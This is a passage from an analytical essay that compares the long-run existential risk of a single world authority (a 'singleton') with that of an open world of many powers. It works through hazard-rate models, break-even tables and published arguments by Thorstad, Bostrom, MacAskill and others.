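Suppose the open world has a 60% chance of reaching lasting safety and the singleton project has a 70% chance. Under a survival-first rule, the singleton is better however much value is lost, unless the loss itself counts as a catastrophe. The singleton has the higher expected value only if q is above 0.86. At q = 0.8, the project's existential impact is +0.10 and its trajectory impact is 0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.14, for a net loss of 0.04.

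The Strong World Government case and its recurring version both fit this rule. In the original, the open world has a 99% chance of safety and the world government 100%, so q must exceed 0.99, and 0.95 is too low. In the recurring version, the open world has no chance of lasting safety, so any positive q is enough. The two versions reach opposite verdicts because they assume different values of a.

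| Chance that the open world becomes safe (a) | b = 50% | b = 70% | b = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 60% | above 1 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 90% | above 1 | above 1 | 1 |

The table gives the lowest q at which expected value favours the singleton. An entry of "Above 1" means the singleton would have to be better than the open world, which is not part of the hazard-rate argument.

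Even a small value of a makes a large difference. With h fixed at 1%, s at 0.01% and no transition risk, the break-even value was 0.01. If we add 10% credence that the open world's hazard is also 0.01%, its expected future grows from 99 centuries to 1,089, and the break-even value rises to 0.11. That is enough to make the open world the better choice when a century under the singleton is worth a twentieth as much as one in the open world, a value that clearly favored the singleton before.

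The acceptable transition risk is also lower if the open world has a chance of lasting safety. If that chance is 60% and the singleton is certain to be safe once it exists, then at q = 0.95 creating the singleton has the higher expected value only if the transition risk is below about 37%. The limit was about 90% in the earlier model, in which the open world had no such chance.

Published guesses about humanity's chance of lasting safety vary widely. *Extinction risk and longtermism* considers a credence of 5 or 10% reasonable, and quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to put the chance of surviving a full billion years very high or very low. In a comment on *The discount rate is not zero*, Carl Shulman puts the chance of reaching a robustly safe state above 50%. If b is 70%, using these figures for a gives break-even values of 0.07, 0.14 and at least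 0.71. The published figures are not quite estimates of a, because they include the chance that humanity becomes safe through a singleton.

Thorstad would object to choosing such numbers without strong evidence. In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, published in December 2025, he criticises writers who answer doubts about a claim by giving it a "nontrivial" probability. The version of the time of perils hypothesis that makes the future enormously valuable combines several claims:

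- risk is very high now, perhaps 10 to 20% this century
- it will fall sharply within a few centuries
- the fall will be four or five orders of magnitude
- risk will then stay low, without exception, for a million or a billion years

Thorstad does not think it obvious that this combination should be given a probability anywhere near 1%. Countless strong claims can be made about the distant future, and most must have tiny probabilities because they contradict one another. For example, he would assign a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰ to a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever.

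The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, one of the people he criticizes, had argued that a 1% chance of extremely high stakes is enough to make the stakes high in expectation. Yetter-Chappell replied in the comments that he was explaining how expected value works and had chosen the numbers for illustration. He also considers the time of perils far more credible than the carols. The two disagree more about which hypotheses to take seriously than about the arithmetic.

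This dispute affects both sides of the comparison. A singleton project also has to reduce risk by several orders of magnitude and keep it there for an enormous time, so doubts about lasting safety lower b as well as a. If these doubts halve both, a/b and the break-even value stay the same. A defender of the singleton has to argue that lasting safety is hard to reach in an open world and considerably easier under one authority.

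### What the rule takes for granted

Comparing a with bq assumes that the two worlds are equally safe once they reach lasting safety. If the safe open world has a hazard of 0.1% per century and the safe singleton 0.01%, the singleton's future lasts about ten times as long. With a at 60% and b at 70%, the break-even value of q drops from 0.86 to 0.09. Over a shorter horizon the difference is smaller, since both worlds would probably survive to the end of it.

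The rule also ignores everything that happens before safety or without it. This makes little difference when a and b are reasonably large. Suppose lasting safety means a hazard of 0.01%, and failure to reach it in either world means a permanent hazard of 1%. If a is 60% and b is 70%, the full calculation gives a break-even value of 0.859, while the rule gives 0.857. The early centuries can also be neglected if they are worth far less than later ones. A comment on Thorstad's 2022 paper suggests that the present century may be worth less than a billionth of a later one, judging by the share of the sun's energy that humanity uses. But if a and b are as small as one in a million, and later centuries are no better than this one, the rule fails because the early centuries contain nearly all the value.

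The third assumption is that a catastrophe leaves nothing of value. But a failed singleton project could produce a permanent tyranny, which might be worse than nothing. Suppose every failure did so, and that the tyranny had a value of −0.1, on a scale where a good future is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0. With a at 60% and b at 70%, the break-even value would rise from 0.86 to 0.90. If the tyranny had a value of −1/3, the break-even value would be 1, so a successful singleton would have to be as good as a good future in the open world.

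Discounting changes the comparison more than any of these. Economists often give future benefits less weight, and *High risk, low reward* distinguishes two reasons for doing so. The first is that the benefits may never arrive. The hazard rates h and s already account for the chance of extinction, so discounting for it again would count it twice. The second is pure time preference, the view that a benefit matters less simply because it comes later.

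A small rate of pure time preference weakens the case for a long-lived singleton with bad values. With h at 1%, s at 0.1% and no transition risk, the break-even value is 0.10 without time preference, 0.91 with a rate of 0.1% a year, and 0.99 with a rate of 1% a year. Most of the singleton's advantage lies in centuries so distant that they hardly count at these rates. In the recurring Strong World Government case, the world government remains slightly better at the lower rate but not at the higher one.

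Many philosophers find pure time preference hard to justify. *The discount rate is not zero* calculates that, at a rate of 1% a year, the welfare of a million people living 1,500 years from now would be worth less than a third of one present person's. Someone who rejects the hazard-rate argument by appealing to pure time preference has to accept valuations like that one.

Bounding value is another way to limit the importance of the distant future. Under what MacAskill and Assadi call bounded total utilitarianism, an outcome's value always rises with total wellbeing but never passes a fixed ceiling. They find this intuitive. They imagine a world with a hundred billion people alive at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, and think no better future could justify a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a 0.1% chance of reaching it.

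A ceiling on a history's total value affects the choice in two opposing ways. One is that low quality matters less, because a long history can make up for it. Suppose a history containing x good centuries is worth 1 − e^(−x/10), so that ten good centuries achieve 63% of all possible value. An open world with a 1% hazard per century has an expected value of about 0.90. A singleton that is certain to last 1,000 centuries, each a twentieth as good, contains the equivalent of 50 good centuries and is worth 0.99. The singleton is therefore the better choice. Without the ceiling, the open world would be better, because it has an expected 99 good centuries to the singleton's 50.

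The same ceiling makes a dangerous founding much harder to justify. Even a singleton with a relative value of 0.95 can be worth at most 1, compared with 0.90 for the open world, so the attempt is worthwhile only if the transition risk is below about 10%. Without the ceiling, the maximum acceptable risk would again be about 90%.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt that a ceiling would have such effects in practice. If the value of the universe includes past societies and alien civilisations, humanity can change the total only slightly, and a bounded scale behaves almost like an unbounded one over small changes. The plain calculation with q would then apply again.

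They also find it implausible that there is a limit to how bad a future can be. A future with ten times as much extreme suffering seems about ten times as bad, even if a wonderful future ten times as large is not ten times as good. They estimate that about 10²² star systems are within reach. If a happy future on one planet is already almost as good as any future can be, and suffering could fill all those systems, then a chance of the worst outcome greater than one in 10²² would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. On that view, a singleton's greater chance of lasting would count against it.

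## Whether an open world's risk stays high

The comparison between the two worlds depends almost entirely on the chance that the open world reaches lasting safety by itself. According to Premise 1 of the hazard-rate argument, that chance is close to zero. The premise can hold even if the hazard rate changes over time. The rate could fall too slowly for lasting safety, or stay low for a thousand centuries and then rise again.

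### Rivalry and new weapons

States with no authority above them have a reason to arm, because none of them can be sure what the others are building. A treaty may end competition over one weapon, but research continues, and the next weapon starts the competition again. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom describes an especially dangerous kind of military technology, one that makes war more destructive and increases the advantage of striking first. Two powers that both had it might go to war even though neither wanted to.

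Russell told the House of Lords in 1945 that "it is not enough to make war rare", as quoted in the forum entry *vulnerable world hypothesis*. Rarer wars would lower the hazard rate, but only abolishing war would reduce war's contribution to zero, and over thousands of centuries the risk from even rare wars accumulates.

The 73 years without a nuclear attack that Bostrom counts after Nagasaki are weak evidence about the size of the risk, because they fit both a high rate and a low one. A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war, which comes to 63% per century, would still have left a 48% chance of 73 years without one, while a risk of 1% per century would have made that outcome almost certain.

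A nuclear war would also not necessarily be an existential catastrophe. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at about one in 1,000 over the next hundred years. If that were the only risk and it stayed constant, an open world would have a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries. The case for a high and persistent hazard therefore rests mostly on weapons not yet invented. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad notes that people who think today's risk is high usually blame new technology. Future technology will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise.

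### The Vulnerable World Hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has never drawn one, which he credits to luck rather than careful policy, and it has no way to uninvent a technology.

Bostrom illustrates this with an alternative history. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Building a bomb required several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In the alternative history, it would have required only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could not have kept the secret for long, because he would have had to explain the danger to persuade other physicists to stop publishing, and others would have found the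 method anyway. Bostrom expects that even if governments had tried to confiscate glass and batteries, people would have destroyed many cities, some for extortion or revenge and some just to see what would happen.

The *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* generalises from this story. It holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three features:

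- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes.
- There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are involved.
- People and states have a wide range of motives, and a few of them, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

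One difference between the hypothesis and premise 1 is the severity of the disasters they cover. Bostrom defines devastation as any event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. Humanity could survive many such events, so premise 1 requires the stricter version he also describes, which is about existential catastrophe.

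An open world also need not be in the semi-anarchic condition. If every major power policed its own laboratories thoroughly, the first feature of that condition would be gone, but the powers would still be independent. For dangers from small groups, the hypothesis supports premise 1 only if independent states cannot or will not police their laboratories this way. Dangers from the states themselves are harder to remove without some authority above them.

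A vulnerability can also end. In Bostrom's story, the danger ends if someone finds an affordable way to stop the explosions from doing unacceptable damage, or if people lose the ability to cause them. Otherwise, the world stays vulnerable permanently. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

### Many actors with a small chance each

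Suppose that N actors can each destroy civilisation, and that each has a probability p of doing so in a given century. If they act independently, the hazard rate is the chance that at least one of them does it:

hazard rate = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten million actors each have a one-in-a-billion chance per century of causing a catastrophe, the total hazard is about 1% per century, even though almost none of them would ever be dangerous. To bring the hazard down to 0.01%, either the number of actors or each actor's chance has to fall a hundredfold.

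Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, built a model of this kind to ask why astronomers have found no signs of alien civilisations. In it, a civilisation ends when it can no longer communicate across interstellar space, which happens the first time any actor uses a civilisation-ending technology. The median survival time in years is about 0.7 divided by the product of the number of actors and each actor's annual chance of using the technology.

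For nuclear weapons he puts the number of actors at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. For biotechnology he searched a database of medical research for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. They carried about 1.56 million authors' names, of which about 180,000 appeared on five or more articles. He used this second figure as a stand-in for the number of people who could exploit a dangerous genetic technique. Applying his formula to 180,000 actors gives these results:

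| Annual chance per actor | Hazard rate per century | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 83.5% | 39 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 16.5% | 385 years |
| 1 in a billion | 1.8% | 3,850 years |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.18% | 38,500 years |

Sotos concludes that human civilisation has a median survival time of decades to centuries, even on optimistic assumptions about people's behaviour. But the chance per author, unlike the count of authors, is not based on real data. It differs tenfold from one row of the table to the next, and nobody has evidence precise enough to choose between the rows.

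Sotos describes an earlier model by Cooper in which everyone in a population of ten billion, growing by 2% a year, can attack. Each person has a one-in-ten-million chance per year of releasing a disease that kills half the population on average. Cooper found that extinction, which he defined as fewer than 4,000 survivors, takes 8,000 years on average. This is surprisingly long, since these figures imply about 1,000 releases a year at the start. It probably takes this long because each death also removes a possible attacker, so attacks become rarer as the population shrinks. A model that ends with the first attack leaves out this effect.

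The formula also assumes, among other things, that actors are independent. Suppose instead that each century has a 1% chance of a crisis that makes every actor a hundred times more dangerous, and that there is no danger otherwise. The average chance per actor is still one in a billion, but because the danger is concentrated in rare crises, civilisation has a better chance of escaping it altogether. Its chance of lasting 100 centuries is now 53%, compared with 37% if the actors are independent.

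The assumption that nothing changes matters much more. If better defences halve p every century, the hazards of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on add up to only 2%, and civilisation has a 98% chance of never suffering the catastrophe. If p stays the same and the number of actors doubles every century, civilisation has only a 28% chance of lasting seven centuries. The hazard stays at 1% only if the two trends cancel out. So although the formula shows how an open world could be dangerous, it can't show that the danger lasts, because it assumes that the balance between attack and defence never changes.

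### Better defences

Sotos thinks that defence generally lags behind attack. He also reports an argument from Cooper, based on a theorem in computing that no program can stop every possible piece of invasive, self-replicating software. If a medical treatment is like a program, no treatment can stop every possible pathogen. Sotos is not sure that the theorem strictly applies. Even if it does, some defences work without recognising the threat, such as a filter that can block new viruses as well as old ones.

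Carl Shulman had defences of this sort in mind when he argued in a 2022 forum comment that existential risk will quite probably approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. The forum entry *Time of perils* reproduces his reasons:

1. Wealth and technology will make humanity immune to natural disasters.
2. Cheap detection, barriers and sterilisation everywhere will give protection against biological threats.
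3. Advanced technology will let neutral countries withstand a nuclear winter.
4. Cheap local production will shorten supply chains, so they can regrow after a disruption.
5. Space colonies will protect civilisation against local disasters.
6. AI systems that pursue the goals people intended will block threats from systems that do not, and many other threats.
7. Advanced technology will make stable policies possible. For example, the same AI police could enforce treaties against wars of mass destruction for billions of years.

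The first five reasons describe ways to withstand a disaster that could work in a world of many powers. The seventh relies on AI police. If they could enforce a treaty on every state for billions of years, and no state could overthrow them, they would come very close to a singleton in Bostrom's sense. Someone who expects safety mainly by this route could accept premise 1, since they think the risk falls because the world stops being fully open. Shulman estimates that humanity will more likely than not reach lasting safety, but does not separate the two kinds of route.

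Bostrom suggests measures short of a world authority that would reduce the number of dangerous actors. Governments could check the backgrounds of people who work in some biological laboratories and require licences for amateur work. They could also leave DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies instead of letting anyone buy a machine. He expects these measures to give partial protection against a limited set of threats.

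### Growing wealth spent on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model gives an economic reason to expect lower risk. It applies the idea behind the environmental Kuznets curve to existential risk. The curve is the hypothesis that pollution rises as a poor country grows and then falls once the country is rich. Rich people gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they spend more on protection.

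As *High risk, low reward* explains, the model divides the economy into a sector that produces consumption goods, C, and a sector that produces safety, H. Each sector's output depends on its workers and its technology. The hazard rate at any time is

hazard rate = δ × C^ε ÷ H^β

where δ sets the overall level of danger, ε measures how strongly consumption raises risk, and β measures how strongly safety lowers it. Roughly, the hazard rate falls when β times the growth rate of safety is greater than ε times the growth rate of consumption.

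Long-run risk depends heavily on these numbers. In an invented example, suppose ε and β are both 1, consumption grows by 1% a year and safety by 3%. The hazard then falls by 2% a year. If it starts at 0.2% a year, or about 18% per century, the hazard summed over all future years is 0.1, and civilisation has about a 90% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If ε is 2, the hazard falls by only 1% a year and the chance drops to 82%. If ε is 3, the hazard never falls and catastrophe is certain eventually.

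Aschenbrenner proves that, under a range of conditions, a society that divides its resources optimally between consumption and safety will shift them towards safety fast enough to drive the hazard towards zero. The value of extra consumption has to fall quickly enough as people get richer, and consumption must not raise risk much faster than safety lowers it. Risk may rise for several centuries before it falls. If the conditions hold, humanity has a substantial chance of surviving for billions of years.

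Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has two main objections. The first is that the model's results about consumption may not carry over to technology, which improves both sectors in the model. Consumption drives climate change, but most people who think existential risk is high worry more about engineered diseases and AI, where the danger comes from technology. Safety research can also create danger. A system able to deflect asteroids away from Earth could also deflect them towards it, and Ord, among others, thinks developing one would be a bad idea.

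The later version of the model, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, partly meets this objection because its hazard rate depends on the level of technology. If each level has its own hazard rate, a society that moves quickly through a dangerous level runs less risk there than one that lingers.

Thorstad's other objection is that real societies do not divide their resources optimally. Safety benefits the whole world, but each country bears only part of the global risk and would prefer others to pay. Short election cycles and biases in human judgement also lead countries to spend too little on safety. This matters for the hazard-rate argument because countries can leave the cost to one another only in a world of several powers. An open world may grow rich enough to become safe while no single country has enough reason to pay for it.

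Readers of Thorstad's 2022 paper defended the economic approach in the forum discussion. One argued that people will keep spending on survival until further safety costs more than it is worth, and that engineers routinely make aircraft and computers thousands of times less likely to fail. Thorstad replied that risk also has to fall fast enough, and that Aschenbrenner's model includes a mechanism for the decline but only assumes its speed.

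### Wisdom

The astronomer Carl Sagan, whose phrase "time of perils" gave the hypothesis its name, thought humanity was in danger because its power had grown faster than its wisdom. Ord extends this idea by comparing humanity to a young person who may gain patience, prudence, compassion and other virtues with age. If humanity becomes wiser, an open world could become safe without a ruler.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad objects that Sagan and Ord say little about why humanity would become so much wiser, or how wisdom would cut risk by several orders of magnitude. He takes the example of patience. Some governments have tried citizens' assemblies or commissioners to represent future generations, and such reforms have drawn more attention to climate change. But for the argument to work, a largely impatient public would have to accept great sacrifices for people in the far future, and voters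 may reject any government much more patient than they are. He also expects political unity to bring only limited benefits.

This shows that familiar reforms are probably too weak, but stronger ones may still be possible. One reader of the 2022 paper suggested that people might some day organise themselves into institutions that reliably detect and correct their own errors, but considered this far beyond current abilities.

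### Settlements that fail independently

Space settlement could lower the hazard even if each settlement stayed dangerous. If three settlements each have an independent 10% chance of destruction in a century, the chance of losing all three in the same century is 0.1%. But if there is also a 1% chance of a disaster that destroys all of them at once, the total is about 1.1%, and building more settlements can't bring it below 1%.

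*High risk, low reward* argues that the worst dangers would reach every settlement for a long time to come. Asteroids and supervolcanoes would not, but Ord puts the total natural risk at only one in 10,000 over the next century, compared with one in six for all existential risk. Thorstad thinks a hostile superintelligent machine in control of Earth would probably reach a colony on Mars, and a group able to infect everyone on Earth could probably send the disease to other planets. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but building them will take many millennia. He also cites authors who think space settlement would increase risk by causing military conflict.

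Several readers of Thorstad's 2022 paper thought he underrated the protection that settling space would offer. One suggested that people could live on asteroids or in free-floating habitats, and that the number of colonies could double every century, reaching about ten within four centuries. This reader thought a disaster would then be very unlikely to destroy civilisation unless it deliberately targeted every colony. A colony would also have airlocks and closely monitored air, and people could look for a cure before a disease reached it. Thorstad agreed that COVID-19 would probably not have reached Mars, but he was thinking of a virus that spreads unnoticed to everyone and only then becomes deadly. Another reader disagreed with the defenders of space, arguing that weapons will probably be able to cross astronomical distances while trust will be hard to build across them.

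How much space settlement helps therefore depends on which dangers remain. Distance protects well against accidents and natural disasters, but less well against an enemy who intends to kill everyone. If such enemies cause most of the risk, the world needs some other defence until settlements are light years apart.

### Returning to the dangerous period

An open world might also become safe and then lose that safety. In December 2025, MacAskill described how this could happen. Suppose humanity develops superintelligent AI without catastrophe, and a pandemic or nuclear war later sets technology back by at least a hundred years. MacAskill thinks the survivors would very probably rebuild, and he puts their chance of eventually regaining today's technology well above 95% even if there were only eight million of them. But they would then have to develop the same dangerous technology again. He calls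 the extra existential risk *Sisyphus risk*, after the figure in Greek myth who has to push a boulder uphill over and over.

Let c be the chance of existential catastrophe during one passage through the dangerous period, and g the chance of a setback after a successful passage. If there can be only one setback, and the second passage is as dangerous as the first, the total risk is

c + (1 − c) × g × c

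With c at 17%, roughly Ord's estimate for this century, and g at 10%, the total is 18.4%. For some dangers, the indirect risk is larger than the direct risk. If there is a 5% chance that a later nuclear war causes a setback, and a 10% chance of catastrophe during the second passage, that possibility adds 0.5 percentage points of existential risk, five times Ord's estimate of the direct risk.

In an appendix, MacAskill allows setbacks to happen again and again. Each one returns civilisation to the start, where it faces the same eventual risk as before. The chance that catastrophe happens in the end is then

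c ÷ [1 − (1 − c)g]

With c at 17%, this gives 18.5% if g is 10%, 29% if g is 50%, and 67% if g is 90%. Unless setbacks are very likely, making each passage safer lowers the risk more than preventing setbacks does. When c and g are both 10%, cutting c by one percentage point lowers the risk ten times as much as cutting g by the same amount.

One reader objected that the second passage might be much less dangerous than the first. Tosses of a fair coin are independent, but if a coin has either two heads or two tails, one success guarantees all later ones. Similarly, if controlling superintelligent AI is either feasible or not, and people do not know which, a civilisation that has done it once can probably do it again. MacAskill agreed, and thought that biological risk is more like the fair coin. There are also reasons to expect a more dangerous second passage. Survivors would probably lose most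 technical knowledge, because digital records decay and few people have the relevant expertise, and they might have worse institutions. If the first passage carries a 5% risk and the second 20%, a 10% chance of a setback adds about two percentage points to the total risk.

MacAskill thinks all this modestly supports a more unipolar world, because fewer independent powers could start a devastating war. Some readers doubted that such a world would suffer fewer setbacks, and MacAskill himself warns that a malevolent or incompetent power could lock in a terrible future. His own model also implies that the support is modest. With c at 17% and g at 10%, ending setbacks altogether would raise the chance of lasting safety from 81.5% to 83%. In expected value, that gain would justify permanently losing less than 2% of the future's value.

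### The race between safety and catastrophe

All these routes to safety take time, and a catastrophe could happen first. Suppose lasting safety arrives at a constant rate λ per century, catastrophe arrives at a constant rate h, and whichever comes first settles the matter. The chance that safety comes first is

λ ÷ (λ + h)

If λ is 2% per century and h is 1% per century, safety has a 67% chance of coming before catastrophe, because at any moment it is twice as likely to come next. This is true even though the average wait for one or the other is 33 centuries.

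| Rate at which safety arrives (λ) | Catastrophe rate of 1% | Catastrophe rate of 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% |
| 2% | 67% | 9% |
| 10% | 91% | 33% |
| 50% | 98% | 71% |

The odds depend only on the ratio of the two rates. Faster technological progress that doubled both would bring the outcome sooner without changing the odds, and progress that favoured defence would improve them.

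The formula also assumes that safety, once reached, is permanent. In the discussion of his 2022 paper, Thorstad pointed out that risk might fall by several orders of magnitude and still flare up from time to time. If each flare-up began a new race with a 67% chance of success, the chance of getting through ten of them would be under 2%.

### How confident anyone can be

Some of Thorstad's readers tried to judge the question from general patterns. One reasoned that humanity's long history shows existential risk used to be low, so if it is high now, it must have jumped, and a fall would be hardly stranger than continued high risk. This reader thought it would take strong arguments to put the chance of a fall below 10%. Another replied that risk might also keep rising, swing up and down or wander at random, and that many of these patterns leave it high. But the second reader doubted that such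 reasoning was worth much if it ignored technology, the source of the risk.

Thorstad demands a positive argument from anyone who predicts a sharp and permanent fall in risk, and Premise 1 needs one too. For the danger to last thousands of centuries, people must keep finding new ways to destroy civilisation, or old ones must stay impossible to defend against, and no defence, institution or distance between settlements may ever permanently lower the risk. The growth model and Shulman's list make it hard to be nearly certain that the risk won't fall for good, though they do not prove that it will.

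Thorstad argues that if risk is very high now, there is no good reason to expect it to fall soon. But he does not think risk is very high now, so his objections are not evidence for premise 1 as it stands.

The worse a singleton would be, the more confidence the argument needs that an open world's risk stays high. Suppose an attempt to create a singleton has a 90% chance of leading to lasting safety. If life under it is worth 5% less, the attempt has the higher expected value when the chance that the open world's danger persists until it ends in catastrophe is above about 15%. If life is worth half as much, that chance has to be above 55%, and if a tenth as much, above 91%. Present evidence could justify believing that the chance exceeds the lowest threshold and perhaps the middle one, but hardly the highest.

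## Whether a singleton's risk would fall close to zero

Premise 2 of the hazard-rate argument is that a permanent singleton would have a hazard rate close to zero. A hazard rate combines several dangers, and a single authority would affect them in different ways. The table uses invented numbers to divide an open world's 1% hazard among seven sources, with a guess at how a singleton would change each. The totals are simple sums, which are almost exact when hazards are this small.

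| Source of catastrophe | Open world | Singleton | Effect of the singleton |
|---|---|---|---|
| War between powers | 0.40% | 0 | Removes it |
| Arms races | 0.30% | 0 | Removes it |
| Small groups | 0.24% | 0.02% | Reduces it |
| Rulers' own errors | 0.03% | 0.05% | May make it worse |
| Internal revolt | 0.01% | 0.02% | Could go either way |
| Natural disasters | 0.01% | 0.01% | Mostly leaves it |
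| Threats from outside its reach | 0.01% | 0.01% | Leaves it |
| Total | 1.00% | 0.11% | |

This singleton has a 33% chance of lasting 1,000 centuries, compared with 0.004% for the open world. Over 10,000 centuries, that chance falls to 0.002%. Errors by the rulers make up almost half of the remaining hazard, and without them the chance of lasting 1,000 centuries would be 55%. So even if a singleton abolished war, premise 2 would still depend on the smaller entries, some of which the singleton itself creates.

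### War, arms races and cooperation

Jebari and Adler give three reasons to expect a united world to be safer. The most direct is that great powers would be less likely to fight one another. They argue that only a very large use of weapons of mass destruction could cause extinction, and that only a war between great powers is likely to involve use on that scale. Even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan with their current arsenals would probably not put enough smoke into the air to end humanity. Big wars also spread disease, as the First World War did with the influenza of 1918–1920.

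Rival powers can endanger everyone without fighting, because each fears falling behind and so they rush to develop weapons and neglect safety. The Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme that could produce up to 90 tons of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. Jebari and Adler expect a world system of governance to end this kind of competition, including races to develop AI.

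Their third reason is better cooperation. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries hoarded protective equipment and tests, and some spread false claims about foreign vaccines. A world authority could tax or sanction countries that leave the cost of safety to others. It could also make some defences less dangerous. Carl Sagan argued that a system for deflecting asteroids would increase the risk of extinction without global institutions that could build trust between nations. A world at peace could also spend part of its military budget, $2.4 trillion in 2023, on reducing other risks.

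These reasons strongly support the first two rows of the table and offer some support for the rows on small groups and natural disasters, but they have little bearing on the rest. Nearly all the causes Jebari and Adler list for each major risk are forms of war, rivalry, mistrust or failure to share costs, and none is a mistake by the world authority itself.

In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad argues that unification would help much less. A national government looks after its own citizens and a world government would look after everyone, but the largest countries already contain a good share of humanity. He reasons that unification would therefore multiply the number of people a government is responsible for by at most about twenty, so it could make preventing extinction at most about twenty times as important to those in charge. With Jebari and Adler's population figures, the factor is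 about 24 for the United States, which has 4.2% of the world's people, and about six for China, which has 17%.

Someone who thinks the risk is 20% per century needs a much larger change. Even if risk fell in proportion to the stronger incentive, a twentyfold cut would leave it at 1% per century, and humanity would have almost no chance of lasting 1,000 centuries.

Jebari and Adler reply that unity reduces risk mainly by changing the structure of the international system, which makes war and arms races less likely. It does not have to make leaders care more about extinction. Two governments that both care deeply about human survival may still race to build a weapon if each fears the other will get it first. If neither has a rival, the race ends, whatever share of humanity each used to govern.

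This answers the argument for a limit of twenty, but it does not show how far the total risk would fall. Jebari and Adler think that is hard to predict, and they do not claim the risk would reach zero. They expect the centuries, and perhaps millennia, after unification to be survivable, but accept that their argument may not support survival for a billion years. A hazard rate of 0.1% per century would fit these expectations, but it is too high for a good chance of lasting 1,000 centuries.

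Thorstad's limit covers only ordinary political unity, since he sets aside singletons based on AI, whose permanence is easiest to imagine.

### Dangers that remain without rivals

A singleton could inspect every laboratory in the world, whereas independent states may refuse to let one another do so. The forum post *Singleton* claims only that workable rules for synthetic biology and AI would become "at least conceivable". A singleton would also have to trust the people who guard its own weapons and study dangerous diseases. If there were 1,000 of them, each with a one-in-ten-million chance per century of causing a catastrophe, the combined hazard would be 0.01% per century. That alone would lower the chance of lasting 1,000 centuries to about 90%. Machines could replace these people, but identical machines might all have the same fault.

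A government can prepare for a supervolcanic eruption but cannot prevent it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that natural disasters threaten civilisation mainly by throwing up enough dust to block the sun for a few years. They expect that a well-prepared civilisation of AI systems could easily survive this if it had other sources of energy. Its institutions could therefore outlast an event that killed every human. Whether this would be human extinction depends on whether the AI systems count as humanity's intelligent successors.

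Some threats come from outside the singleton's control. Finnveden and colleagues think alien civilisations are the most likely thing to upset an otherwise stable order, because they might already be more powerful at first contact. Independent human colonies could also become rivals, so to remain a singleton, the authority must either govern all settlers or prevent people from leaving. Keeping everyone on Earth would give up the protection that distant settlements offer against local disasters. The political theorist Daniel Deudney, whose work Jebari and Adler discuss, expects an international system of shared control over weapons to be stable at least as long as Earth is the only geopolitical actor.

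### Extinction, collapse and changing values

A singleton can fail in three ways, each with its own rate per century. The *extinction rate* is the chance that humanity dies out while the singleton is in power. The *collapse rate* is the chance that the singleton loses its supremacy. The *rate of value change* is the chance that it stays in power but adopts different values.

One of these rates can be low while another is high. A regime with no rivals and no rebels might approve an experiment that accidentally kills everyone. Another might break up peacefully into independent states and leave humanity with the risks it faced before.

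Suppose a singleton has no extinction risk but collapses at a rate of 1% per century into an open world with a 1% hazard. The singleton lasts 100 centuries on average and the open world after it another 99, so humanity can expect about 200 centuries. That is twice what it could expect if the world were open from the start, but far from an unlimited future. Its chance of lasting 1,000 centuries is about one in 2,100.

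The calculation can include the singleton's own extinction risk. Let s be the extinction rate, c the collapse rate, and O the expected number of further centuries in the open world. In each century, humanity first has to survive, and then the singleton either continues or collapses. The expected number of centuries is

(1 − s)(1 + cO) ÷ [1 − (1 − s)(1 − c)]

With O at 99, the results are:

| Collapse rate per century | No extinction risk | Extinction risk of 0.1% |
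|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 108 |
| 1% | 199 | 181 |
| 0.1% | 1,099 | 549 |
| 0.01% | 10,099 | 917 |
| 0 | unlimited | 999 |

If the extinction risk is 0.1% and the regime's collapse rate starts at 1%, making the regime ten times as durable adds 368 centuries to humanity's expected survival, and a second tenfold improvement adds another 368. Perfect durability would then add only 82 more, because the extinction risk still limits how long humanity can expect to last, and better security for the regime does not lower that risk.

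People might also rebuild a collapsed singleton. If people in the open world had a 1% chance per century of setting up a new one, and could do so without danger, the expected total in the example would rise from 199 centuries to 298. But founding a new one would probably carry its own transition risk, which would reduce the gain.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill considers the persistence of values much more important than the survival of a particular ruler or regime. In the hazard-rate argument, the permanent loss comes from lasting values rather than from the lasting monopoly of power that provides the safety. But a change in values could also affect safety, because a regime founded to prevent extinction might, after ten thousand years, have leaders who no longer care much about preventing it.

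### How a regime might become permanent

No government has lasted even 10,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues write that past regimes fell or changed for reasons such as foreign invasion, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and rebellions by subjects or soldiers. Nazi Germany, which Hitler called the "Thousand-Year Reich", fell after 12 years when it lost a world war.

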